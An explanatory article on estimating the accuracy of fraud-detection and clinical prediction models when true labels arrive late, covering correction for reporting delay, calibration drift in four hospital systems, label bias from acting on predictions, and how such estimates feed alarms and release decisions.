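A bank often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the cardholder complains. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes how Microsoft recorded each purchase as "not fraud" until a bank reversed the payment, so recorded fraud rates for recent weeks were too low. If customers report 60% of frauds within a month, a month-old batch with a reported fraud rate of 0.6% has a true rate of about 1% (0.6% divided by 0.6). This correction works only while customers keep reporting at the same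 speed.

Late labels can also make a good detector look poor. In *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), a detector flagged 81 known fraudsters and 385 users with no fraud label, so its precision was only 17% if all the unlabelled users were innocent. The researchers checked a random 20 of the 385 about 15 months later. The platform had deactivated all 20 accounts, and the case notes pointed to payment fraud. If deactivation is a reliable sign of fraud, the precision was at least 88%, with 95% confidence.

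Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) at Mastercard tried to estimate a fraud model's performance during the one to six months before labels arrive. In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, they train a second model to predict which of the fraud model's predictions will be wrong, using transactions later than those the fraud model was trained on. They then count the predicted errors to estimate missed frauds and false alarms. They tested the method by replaying past transactions, and report that it detected declining performance better than statistical tests for shift.

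One of their formulas estimates the share of fraud, by value, that the model catches. It would not work as printed in live use because it divides by the total value of the true frauds, which a bank doesn't know until the labels arrive. The bank would have to estimate that total too.

Accuracy is hardest to estimate when fraudsters change tactics without changing how their payments look. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days on about 590,000 transactions. Monitoring the inputs and the model's scores detected every simulated change that affected the inputs, but missed the change that affected only which transactions were fraudulent, as the theory predicts.

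### Four clinical systems in live use

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four prediction systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody retrained them or changed their settings. The table compares their performance before release and from the seventh month of use onwards. A calibration slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme.

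| What the system predicts | Delay before labels arrive | AUC, before and after | Calibration slope, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 1–3 days | 0.82, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatients | 2–8 weeks | 0.84, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.85 |
| Poor outcome after a scan | 7–30 days | 0.86, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.89 |

In Kopanitsa's study, the calibration slopes of the intensive-care and sepsis systems fell to 0.88 and 0.86 within the first six months, while their AUC dropped by only 0.01. Calibration can therefore worsen while a system still ranks patients almost as well as before. Although Kopanitsa did not estimate performance without labels, the results show why such estimates can be unreliable when they are based on a model's own probabilities.

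Calibration was worse in periods when more of the expected inputs were missing or late. A hospital can count missing inputs immediately, so the count can serve as an early warning, though it does not give an accuracy figure. The study was observational, so something else may have caused both the input problems and the worse calibration.

### When a prediction changes its own label

Even when labels do arrive later, they can mislead if doctors have acted on the predictions. Suppose a system flags 100 patients, of whom 80 would have fallen ill, and treatment prevents 60 of those illnesses. The records show only 20 ill patients, so the system's precision appears to be 20% instead of 80%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this bias grows as the system improves patients' health more.

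One solution is to withhold some alerts at random. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated this for models whose alerts leave a patient without a usable label. It withheld 5% of alerts and counted each patient whose alert was withheld as 20 patients. The weighted estimates recovered the true AUC at every alert threshold tested. In a real hospital, however, withholding a useful alert could harm the patient.

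Random checks are easier to justify when they add to patients' care rather than reduce it. If AI reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, nobody routinely finds its mistakes. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random sample of these X-rays, which would give an unbiased estimate of how often the AI misses something.

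### Alarms, fresh labels and release decisions

An organisation can use an accuracy estimate to raise an alarm, decide when to buy new labels, or decide whether to release a network. Raising an alarm is the least demanding use because the estimate only has to fall when accuracy falls.

Setting the alarm level involves a trade-off. Sethi and colleagues typically raise an alarm when the estimated share of fraud caught, by value, drops below 75% of its usual level, or when the model's false alarms rise above 125% of their usual level. If the model usually catches 80% of fraud by value, the estimate has to drop below 60% to raise an alarm. A fall to 61% would go unnoticed unless false alarms also passed their limit.

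More sensitive alarms go off more often by chance. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) monitored 22 input features, and some crossed the alarm level before the simulated change began. An alarm based on labelled results worked well when labels arrived immediately, but never went off during the simulation when they arrived a year late. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents an alarm designed not to go off for harmless shifts, though its detection rate varied between runs.

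A release decision is more demanding because it depends on the actual accuracy. Suppose a company will release a network at a new site only if it is at least 90% accurate. The label-free estimate is 91.5%, so the company releases it, but the true accuracy is 88.5%. With 100,000 inputs a day, the network makes 11,500 errors a day, and the company meant to allow at most 10,000.

The estimation error is 3 points, the same as the combined method's average error when estimating accuracy on the streaming data with missing values. It reverses the decision only because the estimate was close to the threshold, and the same error would not have changed the decision if the estimate had been 97%.

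The company could therefore use the estimate to decide when to buy labels. If its estimates on earlier sites were never more than 3 points too high, it might require an estimate of at least 93% before releasing a network without new labels.

At 91.5%, the company would label a random sample of, say, 400 inputs and release the network only if the whole 95% Wilson interval is above 90%, which requires at least 372 correct answers. A network with a true accuracy of 88.5% gets 354 right on average and has less than a 1% chance of reaching 372.
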